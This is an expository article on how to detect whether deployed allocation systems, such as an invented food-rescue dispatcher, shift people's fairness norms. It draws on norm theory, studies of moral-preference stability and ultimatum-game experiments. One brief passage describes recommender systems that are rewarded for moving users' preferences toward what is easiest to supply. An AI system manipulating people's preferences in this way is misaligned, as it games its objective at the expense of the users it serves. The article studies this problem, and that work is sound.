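# Detecting drift in human fairness norms caused by deployed allocation systems

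## What drift in fairness norms is, and why its cause is hard to establish

An allocation system is a rule or program in use that decides, or recommends, who receives a scarce good or who carries a burden. Transplant services use one to rank waiting patients when a donated kidney arrives. Cook County, Illinois, estimates home values with an algorithm, and the estimates help determine each owner's tax bill. *Fairness Drift* (2026) follows that system through three deployments. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) studies a recommender at Kiva, a nonprofit micro-lender, where a recommendation can steer a lender's money to one borrower instead of another.

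Some designers now build allocation systems from people's opinions about how things should be shared out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes one approach, human-centered mechanism design, in which AI helps to write rules for collective decisions from the preferences people express. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moral Change or Noise?* that designers usually ask for these preferences only once. But living under the system may change people's views. If it does, a later survey that finds they agree with the system is weaker evidence that the system was right.

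Some terms are needed to state the problem exactly. A fairness judgment is one person's answer, on one occasion, to a question about which allocation is fair. A fairness norm is a standard of fair allocation that people in a group hold and expect one another to hold. Drift is a lasting change in a population's fairness norm, whatever its cause, and the deployment effect is the part of a change that would not have happened without the allocation system. (*Fairness Drift* uses the word in another sense. In Cook County the algorithm's values stand still between updates while the housing market moves, so the fairness of the results changes. Drift in a norm needs no change in the results at all; what moves is the yardstick.)

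In an invented example, a food-rescue network collects surplus food from shops and drives it to charities in several cities, much as a real food-donation project in Pittsburgh does. Dispatchers used to choose recipients by habit and phone calls. The network then adopts software that gives recipients' need and driving distance equal weight, and introduces it in some cities earlier than in others. In a yearly survey that begins before the first launch, residents rate how much need should count, from 0 (distance alone) to 100 (need alone). In the first city to adopt the software, the average rating is 70 the year before launch and 60 two years after it. Meanwhile, the share of residents who call the software fair rises from 45% in its first month to 60%.

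The numbers so far do not support the conclusion that the software has persuaded people, or that it has changed them.

### A standard, an expectation and a rating

A resident who answers 70 is giving a personal standard. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* (Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang, 2014) calls this a personal normative belief, meaning what someone thinks people should do. The paper distinguishes it from two beliefs about other people: empirical expectations, which concern what others do, and normative expectations, which concern what others think one should do. In the paper's case, child marriage, a parent may see nothing wrong with a daughter being unmarried at eighteen and still marry her off earlier because the neighbours would disapprove of waiting.

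The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built her account of social norms on that separation. In *The Rules We Live By* she gives the conditions formally. A rule R is a social norm in a population P, for situations of type S, if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to follow R on condition that

- enough others follow it (the empirical expectation), and
- enough others expect them to follow it, with or without the threat of a sanction (the normative expectation).

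The norm is social because the preference is conditional. She writes that she brushes her teeth whatever other people do, but would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to follow seniority. The definition also allows for a norm that hardly anyone likes, because people may keep obeying a rule they privately dislike if each believes that everyone else endorses it.

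A fairness norm, as used here, is a little narrower, since people must both hold the standard and expect it of each other. The food survey therefore measures only half of it. To measure the other half, a survey has to ask residents what they think their neighbours would say. Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao devised a two-step method for this in 2009, which Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough later examined for bias in *Measuring norms* (2024). People first state their own view, and the researchers then pay them for accurately predicting how others answered. Nobody pays for honesty in the first step, so some people may give the answer that sounds good. Still, the two steps together can reveal differences that one question would hide. For example, residents might have moved to 60 privately while still predicting 70 from everyone else, or stayed at 70 while wrongly coming to believe that their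 neighbours had moved.

Expectations seem to matter more than personal standards for predicting behaviour. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, reports that many studies fail to find a link between what people personally believe and what they do, but that studies regularly find one between what people do and what they think their group believes. The personal standard is the more natural thing to examine when deciding whether a system deserves the approval it receives.

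Fairness standards also depend on the good being allocated. Nobody expects the rules for allocating organs to match those for allocating PhD places, to use Bicchieri's examples. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) asked 747 online workers to choose which of two people should get, or lose, a service. Respondents thought it fair to consider a person's upbringing for affordable housing but not for a COVID medication. They favoured older people for palliative care and younger people for life-saving resources. So a survey that asked about "food" one year and "emergency food" the next could show an apparent drift caused only by the change in wording. A single number for need could also miss real changes. The people whom Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues consulted about Kiva raised fairness concerns that went beyond who gets what, and views on those could shift while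 the average answer on need stayed the same.

Perceived fairness is how fair people rate a particular system, as distinct from the standard by which they rate it. The rating can change a lot while the standard stays the same. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about an algorithm that would decide who earned a valuable qualification, then showed each of them a randomly chosen "pass" or "fail". Those who passed rated the algorithm as fairer, and this effect was larger than that of learning whether the algorithm made similar or very different numbers of errors across demographic groups. The result participants saw changed their ratings, but it is unlikely to have changed their standard of fairness so quickly.

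Some surveys measure views of an algorithm's fairness separately from views of the area of decision-making where it is used. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes a survey in which some participants rated the fairness of a whole area first and the algorithm separately, then rated the area again while imagining the algorithm at work in their own country. However, these participants imagined the deployment rather than living under it, and they were asked to rate fairness rather than to state their standard for it.

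### When approval rises

Suppose that residents rate the food software by how close it comes to their own standard. Before launch the average resident wanted need to count for 70, and the software gives it 50, a gap of 20. Two years later the resident wants 60 and the gap has halved. Approval goes up, and nobody has touched the software. The network could have halved the gap by raising the software's weight on need to 60, and approval might have risen by just as much. An approval survey cannot tell these two histories apart. (Nor can it rule out a third, in which new charities open near the depots, more residents see food arrive, and neither the standard nor the software has changed.)

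Approval of an allocation system is evidence that it is well designed only to the extent that a badly designed system would have been less likely to win approval. Suppose a city with fixed standards would end up approving of a well-designed system with probability 0.8 and a badly designed one with probability 0.2. Approval then multiplies the odds that the system is well designed by four. If residents instead adapt to whatever system they live under, so that the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.8, approval multiplies the odds by only 1.125. These figures are also invented, but with any figures, the more readily people adapt, the weaker the evidence their approval provides.

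There are reasons to expect some adaptation. Bicchieri describes an ingrained tendency to slide from what is to what ought to be. Hannan and colleagues draw on John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji's system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated, often without noticing, to favour distributions that look like the status quo. More specific evidence comes from an unpublished study by Bicchieri and Kuang, summarised in *Normative inference and ethical conservatism*, a replication plan by Bicchieri, Čellárová and colleagues. People who learned that a positive behaviour was common tended to infer that others approved of it. They were less ready to infer that a behaviour was common from learning that others approved of it. The pattern was far less regular for negative behaviours. The study concerns how people interpret each other's conduct, and it is an open question whether they interpret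 a program's output in the same way. It also documents inferences about what others approve of, rather than changes in people's own views.

Training can reward a system for changing what people want. A recommender trained to satisfy its users scores better if their tastes move towards whatever is easiest to supply. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces this problem through earlier work on recommender systems. The food software has fixed weights and no such training, so any adaptation of people's fairness norms to it would be a side effect.

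Adaptation is not necessarily bad. Residents may have learned from two years of deliveries that long drives spoil food, and sensibly put less weight on need. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes like this, which come from reflection or new information, from arbitrary ones, such as those due to tiredness. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that schools and public health campaigns shape what people want on purpose, often for good reasons. They propose judging a system by how it changes people's preferences as well as by whether it satisfies them. That requires knowing which changes the system caused, and comparing preferences before and after deployment is not enough to establish this.

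### The answer nobody gives

The usual way to define a causal effect is by potential outcomes. For each resident i, two years after launch, imagine two answers to the survey question:

- Yᵢ(1), the answer the resident gives if the city has adopted the software;
- Yᵢ(0), the answer the same resident would have given on the same day if it had not.

The deployment effect on that resident is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and the effect on the city is the average of these differences across residents. In a city with the software, the survey records Yᵢ(1) but cannot record Yᵢ(0), even with a larger sample or a better questionnaire, because everyone who answers it lives in a city where the software was deployed.

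What the survey does have is the answer from before launch. Provided that residents were not already reacting to news of the software, the observed change splits into two parts:

observed change = deployment effect + change that would have happened anyway

For the first city, the left-hand side is −10. If answers would have stayed at 70 without the software, the deployment effect is −10. If they would have fallen to 63 anyway, it is −3. If they would have risen to 75, it is −15, which is larger than the observed drop. Every method for measuring a deployment effect is a way of estimating the second term from something observable.

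In the definition, "without the software" means that dispatchers allocate by their own habits, so the effect compares one arrangement with another. Because a norm rests on what people expect of each other, one resident's answer may depend on whether the neighbours also live under the software. The choice between 1 and 0 therefore has to apply to the whole city rather than to each person separately.

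### What else could have moved the answers

Food prices might jump in every city at once in the second year. Kanwal and Tran review research in which scarcity pushes people towards immediate relief, and a price shock could well raise the weight residents put on need, which would hide part of a fall caused by the software. Other events that affect every city, such as a recession or a national scandal about food waste, could raise or lower that weight.

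The average answer may also shift because the people answering have changed. Suppose half of the original residents answered 80 and half answered 60, for an average of 70. If everyone in the first half moves away or stops replying, the average drops to 60 even though nobody has changed their mind. This example is extreme, but heavy drop-out is common. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, which lasted about two weeks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and only 132 completed all five. Over longer periods, the population also changes as younger generations with different values replace older ones.

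Even people who stay give inconsistent answers. Participants in the same study changed their answer to a repeated question around 6–20% of the time, although no system had been deployed.

Asking people about fairness can also change their views. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people often form a preference only when asked, influenced by wording and question order, and conclude that elicitation is itself an intervention. A resident who has to put a number on need every spring may think about it more than their neighbours do. Discussion can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of undergraduates before and after a one-hour lecture and discussion on algorithmic fairness, in which more of them afterward supported using algorithms in place of judges in criminal justice. A software launch tends to bring meetings and newspaper stories too. By the definition above, any change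 these cause is part of the deployment effect, since they would not have happened otherwise, but it is a different finding from a change caused by years of living with the deliveries.

Finally, residents can come to interpret the question differently while their underlying view stays the same, which researchers call response shift. Once they have learned that the software calculates "need" from, say, income and household size, an answer of 60 may refer to that score, whereas the earlier 70 referred to hunger as they pictured it. Comparing the city with one that doesn't use the software would help control for the food prices, but residents of the second city wouldn't have learned the software's definition of need, so the change in meaning would look like a change in norm.

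## Repeated elicitation: what changes when nothing has been deployed

The network would need to know how much the average answer changes without the food software before crediting the software with moving it from 70 to 60. Researchers can measure this by asking the same people the same questions several times over a period when nothing relevant happens. Few have done this for questions about allocation. The best evidence comes from studies of choices between kidney patients, in which people contradicted themselves fairly often on hard cases and almost never on easy ones. How much this inconsistency matters for detecting drift depends partly on the form of the question.

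### Five ways to ask

The invented food survey uses a rating scale, which is cheap to run and takes seconds to answer. Residents use it to report their personal standards, and Bicchieri and Xiao's two-step method extends it to measure the shared norm. Comparing ratings over several years is difficult because the numbers on the scale have no fixed meaning. A 70 may not mean the same thing to two residents, or to the same resident three years later.

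A paired choice removes the scale. The respondent sees two recipients, say a nearby food bank with half-full shelves and one forty minutes away with empty shelves, and picks one. If the same pair appears in every wave (each round of the survey), researchers can easily see a switch. This again measures a personal standard, provided the question is who *should* get the food. One pair gives little information, however, because someone's views can change a lot without changing their choice. Researchers therefore ask about dozens of pairs and fit an individual model, a set of numerical weights that predicts which recipient that person would choose.

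In a third method, a computer generates descriptions of recipients at random. Hannan and colleagues described people by eight attributes, such as age, health and number of children, which allowed 25,920 combinations, and each respondent chose one person from each of ten random pairs. Because the attributes were combined at random, comparing how often respondents chose people with and without children estimates the effect of having children. Ten answers are too few to show much about any one respondent, so the method suits a population's average standard better than a person's own. In long studies, every wave can use new descriptions, so respondents can't repeat answers they remember. But every wave has to draw from the same mix of attributes. The measured effect of children is an average over the other attributes, so a wave with more elderly recipients could produce a different effect even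 if nobody's view had changed.

Hannan and colleagues also asked respondents afterwards to rate how important each attribute had been to them. The ratings broadly matched the choices, except that respondents believed they had relied on health problems more than their choices showed. If a survey used ratings one year and choices the next, that discrepancy could look like drift.

None of these answers has consequences for anyone. Economists deal with this by recruiting an impartial spectator, a person with no stake who divides real money between two others. In a common version, two strangers do the same online job, one of them receives the whole bonus, and the spectator may move part of it to the other. The experimenters then pay out what the spectator decided, so the answer affects real people but not the spectator. The method still measures the spectator's personal standard, and only for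 sharing money. Views about a bonus may not carry over to food, and no ethics board would let survey respondents assign kidneys. Inflation also changes what the same bonus is worth over a decade.

The Krupka-Weber game, which Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber published in 2013, is designed to measure the shared norm. Respondents read about an action, rate how socially appropriate it is, and earn money if their rating matches the most common one in their group. This rewards them for reporting what they think others will report rather than their own opinion. Their ratings therefore correspond closely to the normative expectation in Bicchieri's definition, but don't measure the personal half of a fairness norm.

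The game can produce false evidence of drift because it pays residents for matching each other's answers, and they can match on any conspicuous answer. Once everybody in a city knows that the software gives need and distance equal weight, residents can easily converge on "equal weight is appropriate", even if few of them think their neighbours approve of it. Researchers could then report a new norm when the software had only made one answer more conspicuous. Asking the same residents for their own standard, and for an unpaid account of what their neighbours think and why, would offer some protection against this error.

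### The same kidneys, ten times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave the same people the same choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients, and participants chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The choices were hypothetical, but participants first learned that the patient they passed over would probably remain on dialysis and die within a year, according to *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024), which used data from the same survey.

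The researchers repeated six of the 60 pairs in every session, and in Study Two they repeated them twice per session. They swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeated pairs hard to recognise. Study One recruited 30 people and described patients by decades of life gained, child dependents, drinking before diagnosis and past serious crimes. Study Two recruited 82 people and used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Many participants missed sessions. The researchers kept those who gave at least 300 of the 600 requested answers, which left 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

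The researchers defined a participant's stability on a pair as the share of occasions on which the participant chose the patient they picked more often. Picking the same patient eight times out of ten gives 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who decided by coin toss on twenty occasions would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

On the three pairs designed to be uncontroversial, more than 99% of answers in both studies favoured the same patient, and stability in Study Two ranged from 99.0% to 99.6%. Stability was lower on the controversial pairs. One pair in Study Two set an underweight patient who had waited five years, had an elderly dependent and would gain ten years of life against an obese patient who had waited three years, had no dependents and would gain twenty. Answers split 53 to 47, and average stability was 86.4%.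 On the other two controversial pairs in Study Two, it was 85.8% and 87.9%. In Study One, only one of the pairs meant to be controversial really divided people, and stability on that pair was 89.7%.

Participants varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points on the controversial pairs. On each controversial pair, many participants gave the same answer every time, while a few chose each option about equally often. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

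Carelessness is not a convincing explanation. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the pair just described). In Study Two, a pop-up window asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. The number of differences between patients does not explain the instability either, since the patients in one uncontroversial pair differed on all five features and answers were still 99% stable.

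The closeness of a decision explains more of the instability. The researchers fitted weights to each participant's choices, used them to give both patients in a pair a priority score, and took the difference between the scores. On the controversial pairs, participants were less stable when the scores were closer together (the correlation between score difference and stability was 0.43). This is somewhat circular, because the weights were fitted partly to the repeated pairs, so wavering over a pair would itself pull its two scores together. In the larger follow-up, Keswani and colleagues fitted the weights using only pairs that did not repeat, and people were still less stable on the pairs that were harder for them.

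This result makes drift harder to detect. A modest change in a norm would show up first in close calls, where a small change in weights can flip the choice, but people contradict themselves in those cases even without such a change. Their answers in easy cases are consistent, but only a very large change in the norm would alter them.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked beyond the six repeated pairs. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, used every model to predict the choice in every possible pair (5.76 million of them in Study Two), and counted how often two models of the same person agreed. Comparing predictions avoids the problems of scale that arise in comparing the models' weights. However, sixty answers are not enough to determine a model exactly, so even a perfectly consistent person's models would disagree. To find out by how much, the researchers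 simulated a respondent who applied a fixed list of rules. In Study Two, the kidney went to whoever had waited longer, with ties going to whoever had more elderly dependents, and so on down the list. The simulated respondent answered the same pairs as the real participants, and the researchers fitted models to its answers in the same way.

| Average agreement between two models | Study One | Study Two |
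|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Simulated respondent, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people, all sessions pooled | 75.2% | 73.4% |

These figures come from random forests, a flexible kind of model. Simpler logistic models agreed somewhat more often in every row, and the rows stayed in the same order. In Study Two, models of the same person disagreed on about 20% of pairs, and models of the simulated respondent disagreed on about 11%. More than half of the apparent change between sessions could therefore be an artefact of fitting the models.

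Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session, but the comparison doesn't establish this. A person with fixed weights who decided close calls at random would also fall short of the simulated respondent, which never wavers. A better benchmark would be a simulated respondent with fixed weights and the measured amount of wavering.

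The follow-up by Keswani and colleagues has stronger evidence of real change. Among its 404 participants, models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Random answering alone would not produce that pattern, because answers a day apart would differ as much as answers ten days apart. But the correlation was weak (−0.12), and two weeks is a short time to look for change.

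The 196 participants who gave the steadier answers to repeated pairs tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them; their choices fit both explanations. No system had been deployed, but if a hospital had introduced a kidney allocation system based on two or three features between the first session and the last, a before-and-after comparison would have shown these participants moving closer to how the system makes decisions.

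### Changes that do not last

Ratings also change when people are asked again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should carry out the sacrifice, then rated the same dilemmas six to eight days later with the characters' names changed. On the average dilemma, 49% of participants gave a different rating, and those who did moved by nearly two points. About 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way.

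Dilemmas about killing don't seem to produce less stable judgments than questions about general moral attitudes, even though they are an odd kind of allocation problem and might be unusually unsettling. Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared these dilemmas with two questionnaires about such attitudes and found that responses to all three were about equally stable. For the fairness questions in one of the questionnaires, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two earlier studies, which found test-retest correlations of 0.68 and 0.46.

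Test-retest correlation is the usual measure of an instrument's stability. It runs from 0, when first answers do not predict second answers at all, to 1, when they predict them perfectly. It is easy to misread in a study of drift because it measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another, not whether the group's average has changed. If every resident's rating of need fell by exactly 10 points, the correlation would be 1. The average could also stay the same while the correlation was 0.46. A report on drift therefore needs to include the averages too.

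Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third round and included 241 of them in the analysis. If people had reasoned their way to a new position between the first two rounds, most should have kept it. But *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that participants who had changed a rating once had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only around a sixth of the changed ratings came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. Drift is by definition lasting, so two rounds are too few to identify it, but a third at least lets researchers see whether the new answers hold.

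### How much change noise produces by itself

Suppose each resident has a usual answer to a paired choice and gives it with probability *p*, independently on each occasion. The answers in two waves differ if the resident gives the usual answer and then the unusual one, or the unusual one and then the usual one:

P(different answers) = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.86, about the level on Boerstler and colleagues' controversial pairs, the expected share of people whose two answers differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24%. In a survey of 1,000 people who never change their minds, about 240 would give a different answer the second time. A newspaper could then report that a quarter of residents had switched sides since the software arrived, when none of them had changed their views.

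The 24% figure holds only if everyone wavers equally, which is clearly false. When *p* varies between people, the expected figure drops by twice the variance of *p*. Taking the standard deviation of 14 points at face value, the drop is 2 × 0.14², or about 4 points, which leaves 20%. The figure also depends on each person's answers being independent, which is doubtful. Someone who remembers yesterday's reasoning, or is still in yesterday's mood, will probably repeat yesterday's answer, so two waves a year apart might differ by more than a two-week study suggests.

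The effect on the *average* is much smaller. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 residents usually favour the needier charity and 400 usually favour the nearer one. The expected number choosing the needier charity is 600 × 0.86 + 400 × 0.14 = 572 in both waves. Between the waves, about 120 people switch from need to distance and about 120 switch the other way, so the switches cancel.

In an actual survey they will cancel only roughly. With 1,000 respondents, wavering alone will leave the two waves within about 3 percentage points of each other 19 times out of 20, and with 250 respondents, within about 6. This noise makes a small drift hard to detect but doesn't bias the estimate. Adding respondents, or asking each one about several similar pairs, will reduce the noise.

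That reassurance is conditional, because noise in two-way choices pulls every percentage towards 50, which is why 60% appeared as 57.2%. Noise therefore also shrinks real changes. If the share who usually favour need fell from 60% to 50%, the survey would show a fall of only 7.2 points, from 57.2% to 50%. Consistency may also change. If public argument about the software led people to settle their opinions, and *p* rose from 0.86 to 0.95, support for need would appear to rise from 57.2% to 59% although nobody's usual answer had changed. Researchers can correct for both problems by asking each hard pair twice within a wave, as in Study Two, and estimating *p* separately for every wave.

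Errors on a rating scale average out if people are as likely to answer too high as too low. This can't be true at the ends of the scale, since someone whose real view is the maximum can only err by answering too low. It may not be true elsewhere either. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) compares the incomes people reported in a long-running survey with administrative records, and the errors did not average zero. Researchers can't check fairness judgments this way, because there is no record of a person's true view.

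The German figures also show why it is harder to say which people changed than whether the average did. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences. It was close to 94% for incomes in a single wave and below 59% for changes in income between waves, assuming that errors are unrelated to true income (an assumption the same data cast doubt on). Subtracting one wave from another removes most of the real differences between people, because they persist, and keeps the errors from both waves. Moral ratings seem to be much less reliable than reported income to begin with, so a list of residents whose norms the software appeared to change would include many whose answers had only fluctuated.

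### When the question changes its meaning

A change in how people interpret the question can shift their answers in one direction. Unlike random wavering, that shift won't average out, however large the sample.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) shows some of the reasoning behind paired choices. The researchers interviewed 20 people in the United States about kidney allocation and had them reason aloud over three pairs, two of them taken from cases on which Boerstler and colleagues' participants had wavered. Half of the interviewees used thresholds or other rules that a simple sum of weights does not capture. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Others counted dependents only if they were young. Four people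 changed their opinions during the interview. One of them had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then found them useful as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, which a forced choice between A and B would have hidden.

The interviewees also disagreed about what the features stood for. Some took years on the waiting list to mean urgency, while others took it to mean how long the patient had already suffered, or simply whose turn it was. So a population could drift from "first come, first served" to "sickest first" without changing its choices between pairs of patients, as long as the patient who had waited longest also seemed the sickest. Its choices could also change while its principles stayed the same, if people came to interpret time on the waiting list differently.

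This last case is response shift. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz set out three forms of it in 1999, for research on how patients rate their quality of life. In the food survey, *recalibration* would mean that residents use the numbers differently, so that after hearing of cities where need counts for everything, they now call 60 what they used to call 70. *Reprioritisation* would mean that the relative importance of the components of need changes, so that household income comes to matter more than empty shelves. *Reconceptualisation* would mean that "need" comes to mean something else to residents, such as the score the software calculates.

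Reordered priorities are sometimes the drift itself. If residents come to rank distance above need in a survey about need and distance, that is the change the survey is meant to detect. It counts as response shift only when the reordering happens within a term whose meaning is assumed to be fixed. Researchers have to decide which terms those are before the first wave, because afterwards they will be tempted to call an unwelcome result a measurement problem.

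Anchoring vignettes are a remedy for recalibration. Respondents rate themselves and a few invented people, whose descriptions stay the same in every round. For the food survey, one vignette might read, "Maria would send the van forty minutes past three well-stocked charities to reach one with empty shelves." Residents place Maria and then themselves on the scale from 0 to 100. If they put Maria at 80 and themselves at 70 before launch, and Maria at 70 and themselves at 60 two years later, they are 10 points below her both times. The most likely explanation is that they now use the scale differently. If Maria stays at 80 while they move to 60, there is much stronger evidence that their views changed. Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004. In their best-known example, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed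 once vignettes put both groups on a common scale.

The method works only if people use the scale in the same way for Maria as for themselves, and everyone takes Maria's description to express the same position in every wave. A deployment can undermine the second condition. Residents who have learned that long drives spoil food may now see Maria as reckless rather than generous, and so rate her differently. A resident who has come to care less about need may also rate her as more extreme than before. Vignettes about deliveries are therefore least reliable in the cities where the software has changed what people know about deliveries.

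Tests of measurement invariance approach the problem statistically. They need several questions that all reflect the same standard, for example about empty shelves, low income, large families and distance from a supermarket. The usual model writes a person's answer to question *j* in wave *t* as

answer = τⱼₜ + λⱼₜ × (underlying standard in wave *t*) + error

where λ, the loading, is how strongly the answer follows the underlying standard, and τ, the intercept, is the answer expected from someone whose standard is at zero. Researchers check first that the same questions hang together in each wave, then that the loadings are equal across waves, then that the intercepts are. Only if all of this holds can they read a change in the average answers as a change in the average standard. Suppose residents learn that the software defines need by income. Answers to the income question might then rise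 on their own while the others stay put. The intercept for that question would change, and the test would flag it.

The test cannot detect a shift that affects every question equally. If residents recalibrate the whole scale by 10 points, all the answers fall together, and the fall appears in the model as a change in the underlying standard. Because the test compares questions with one another, researchers still have to judge which ones kept their meaning when some move and others do not. A small survey may pass only because it had too few respondents to reveal a difference. A failed test shows that something about the questions changed but does not identify the cause, and some of the changes it detects may be real changes in how people think about income.

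The most basic precaution is to keep the wording fixed. Hannan and colleagues tested the effect of small changes by asking some respondents who should get a service and others whom it would be "most fair" to give it to. The difference affected answers about help with college tuition, but had no statistically clear effect for housing, pain relief or life-saving treatment. Asking whom to take a service away from, instead of whom to give it to, changed answers about tuition and pain relief. Answers to high-stakes questions may therefore be less sensitive to wording, but nobody could know that in advance for a new subject, and keeping a sentence unchanged takes no effort. Concrete wording also helps, because "shelves empty for two days" leaves less room for reinterpretation than "need".

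The meaning of a question can change even when its wording doesn't, and the background information given with it matters as much as the question itself. Before the interviews about kidney allocation, Keswani and colleagues told participants that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Several interviewees used that figure as a threshold, giving weight to waiting time only once it reached the five-to-ten-year range. If survival on dialysis improved before the next wave, researchers would have to either repeat a briefing that was no longer true or change the question.

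## Laboratory experiments: whether experienced allocations change what people call fair

Asking people the same questions repeatedly shows how much their answers change when nothing has happened. To learn how much an allocation system adds to that change, researchers need a second group of similar people who have not lived under it. In a laboratory, they can assign people to the two groups at random. Both groups then waver, tire and misread questions about equally, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the experience caused the difference. The average answer in the unexposed group stands in for Yᵢ(0), the answer a person would have given without the system, which nobody can observe in a city that has adopted the food software.

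In laboratory experiments, people who were used to generous offers turned down offers that other people accepted. The experiments measured refusals rather than opinions, so it is less certain that these people changed their minds about what is fair. Experiments with AI are newer, and most address a different question, such as how people behave when an AI is learning from them.

Many of these studies use the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a split of some money, and another, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people regularly turn down low ones. Economists therefore treat the lowest offer a person will accept as a sign of what that person considers fair.

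### A generous market and a stingy one

Herz and Taubinsky, in *What Makes a Price Fair?* (2018), gave people different market histories and then put them all in the same game. The main experiment had 150 participants, mostly students in Zurich, who played two phases of fifteen rounds each. In each round of the first phase, a proposer offered a responder a split of 100 chips, and the responder was much like a buyer facing a posted price. Each chip was worth three times as much money to the proposer as to the responder.

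A lottery placed each participant in one of two markets. In the generous market, two proposers competed for one responder, who could accept one offer and leave the other proposer with nothing. In the stingy market, one proposer faced two responders, and if both accepted, one was picked at random to get the deal. Proposers offered 78 chips on average in the generous market and 31 in the stingy one. The gap came from competition, not from anyone deciding that responders deserved more in one market than in the other.

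In the second phase, everyone played the ordinary ultimatum game with one proposer and one responder, and changed partners at random after each round. Before seeing an offer, responders entered the smallest number of chips they would accept, and the computer rejected any offer below that. They did not know which market their partner had come from. Each participant received money for only one phase, chosen at random, so high earnings in the first phase could not make people demand more in the second.

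In the first round of this game, the lowest offer that responders from the stingy market would accept averaged 36 chips. For those from the generous market, it averaged 49, or 36% more. Because chips were worth more to proposers, these figures correspond to about 16% and 24% of the money the two players would share. Both groups would therefore accept far less than an equal division of the money, which would have required 75 chips.

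The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than the evidence for an immediate one. The 13-chip difference in the first round had a standard error of about 4 chips. Over all fifteen rounds, the difference averaged about 10 chips, with a standard error of 5, and was significant only at the 10% level. The paper describes the fading both as a loss of about half the effect and as a slight decline to about 10 chips. Its straight-line estimate, a loss of 0.44 chips per round or about 6 chips over the phase, is closer to the first description. Some fading is unsurprising, since both groups were now playing the same game and their experiences were becoming more alike.

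### A higher standard or a stronger objection

Standard economic models of fairness assume that people judge outcomes against a fixed yardstick, usually an equal split. Herz and Taubinsky let the yardstick depend on experience. For a responder who gets less than seems fair, their model gives the value of a deal as

U = x − β(rT − x)

Here x is the responder's money and T is the total both players receive. The reference point, r, is the share of the total the responder feels entitled to, and β is how much it bothers the responder to fall short of that share. Rejecting the offer is worth zero, so accepting the lowest acceptable offer is also worth zero, which gives x = β(rT − x).

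An offer of x chips leaves the proposer with 100 − x chips worth three times as much, which makes the total T = x + 3(100 − x) = 300 − 2x. Substituting this and solving for x gives

lowest acceptable offer = 300βr / (1 + β + 2βr)

The result rises with r and also with β. Responders may hold out for more because they feel entitled to a larger share, or because they feel entitled to the same share and mind more when they don't get it. As Herz and Taubinsky acknowledge, their data cannot separate these explanations. They estimated the model both ways, and each version reproduces the offers that responders would accept in the first round:

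| | After the stingy market | After the generous market |
|---|---|---|
| If only the entitlement changed (β = 0.67) | r = 0.39 | r = 0.61 |
| If only the sensitivity changed (r = 0.5) | β = 0.46 | β = 0.94 |
| Lowest acceptable offer, either way | 36 chips | 49 chips |

Only a change in r is a change in a fairness standard. If β changed instead, everybody still thought that half was fair, but people from the generous market were willing to give up more money for fairness. This could happen if high offers draw attention to fairness while low offers draw attention to cash. The same ambiguity would arise with the food software. Residents who had stopped complaining about its decisions might have come to see them as fair, or might still think them unfair but no longer find objecting worthwhile.

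Herz and Taubinsky have evidence against some simpler explanations. If people had merely become used to earning a lot, responders from the generous market would have found it more painful to leave with nothing and would have rejected fewer offers, but they rejected more. Responders also don't seem to have simply repeated numbers they had seen, since in the first phase they only accepted or rejected offers and never entered a number. In a later version, everyone also saw the average offers in the other market. This information did not change how people played in the first phase, but it did affect what they would accept in the second.

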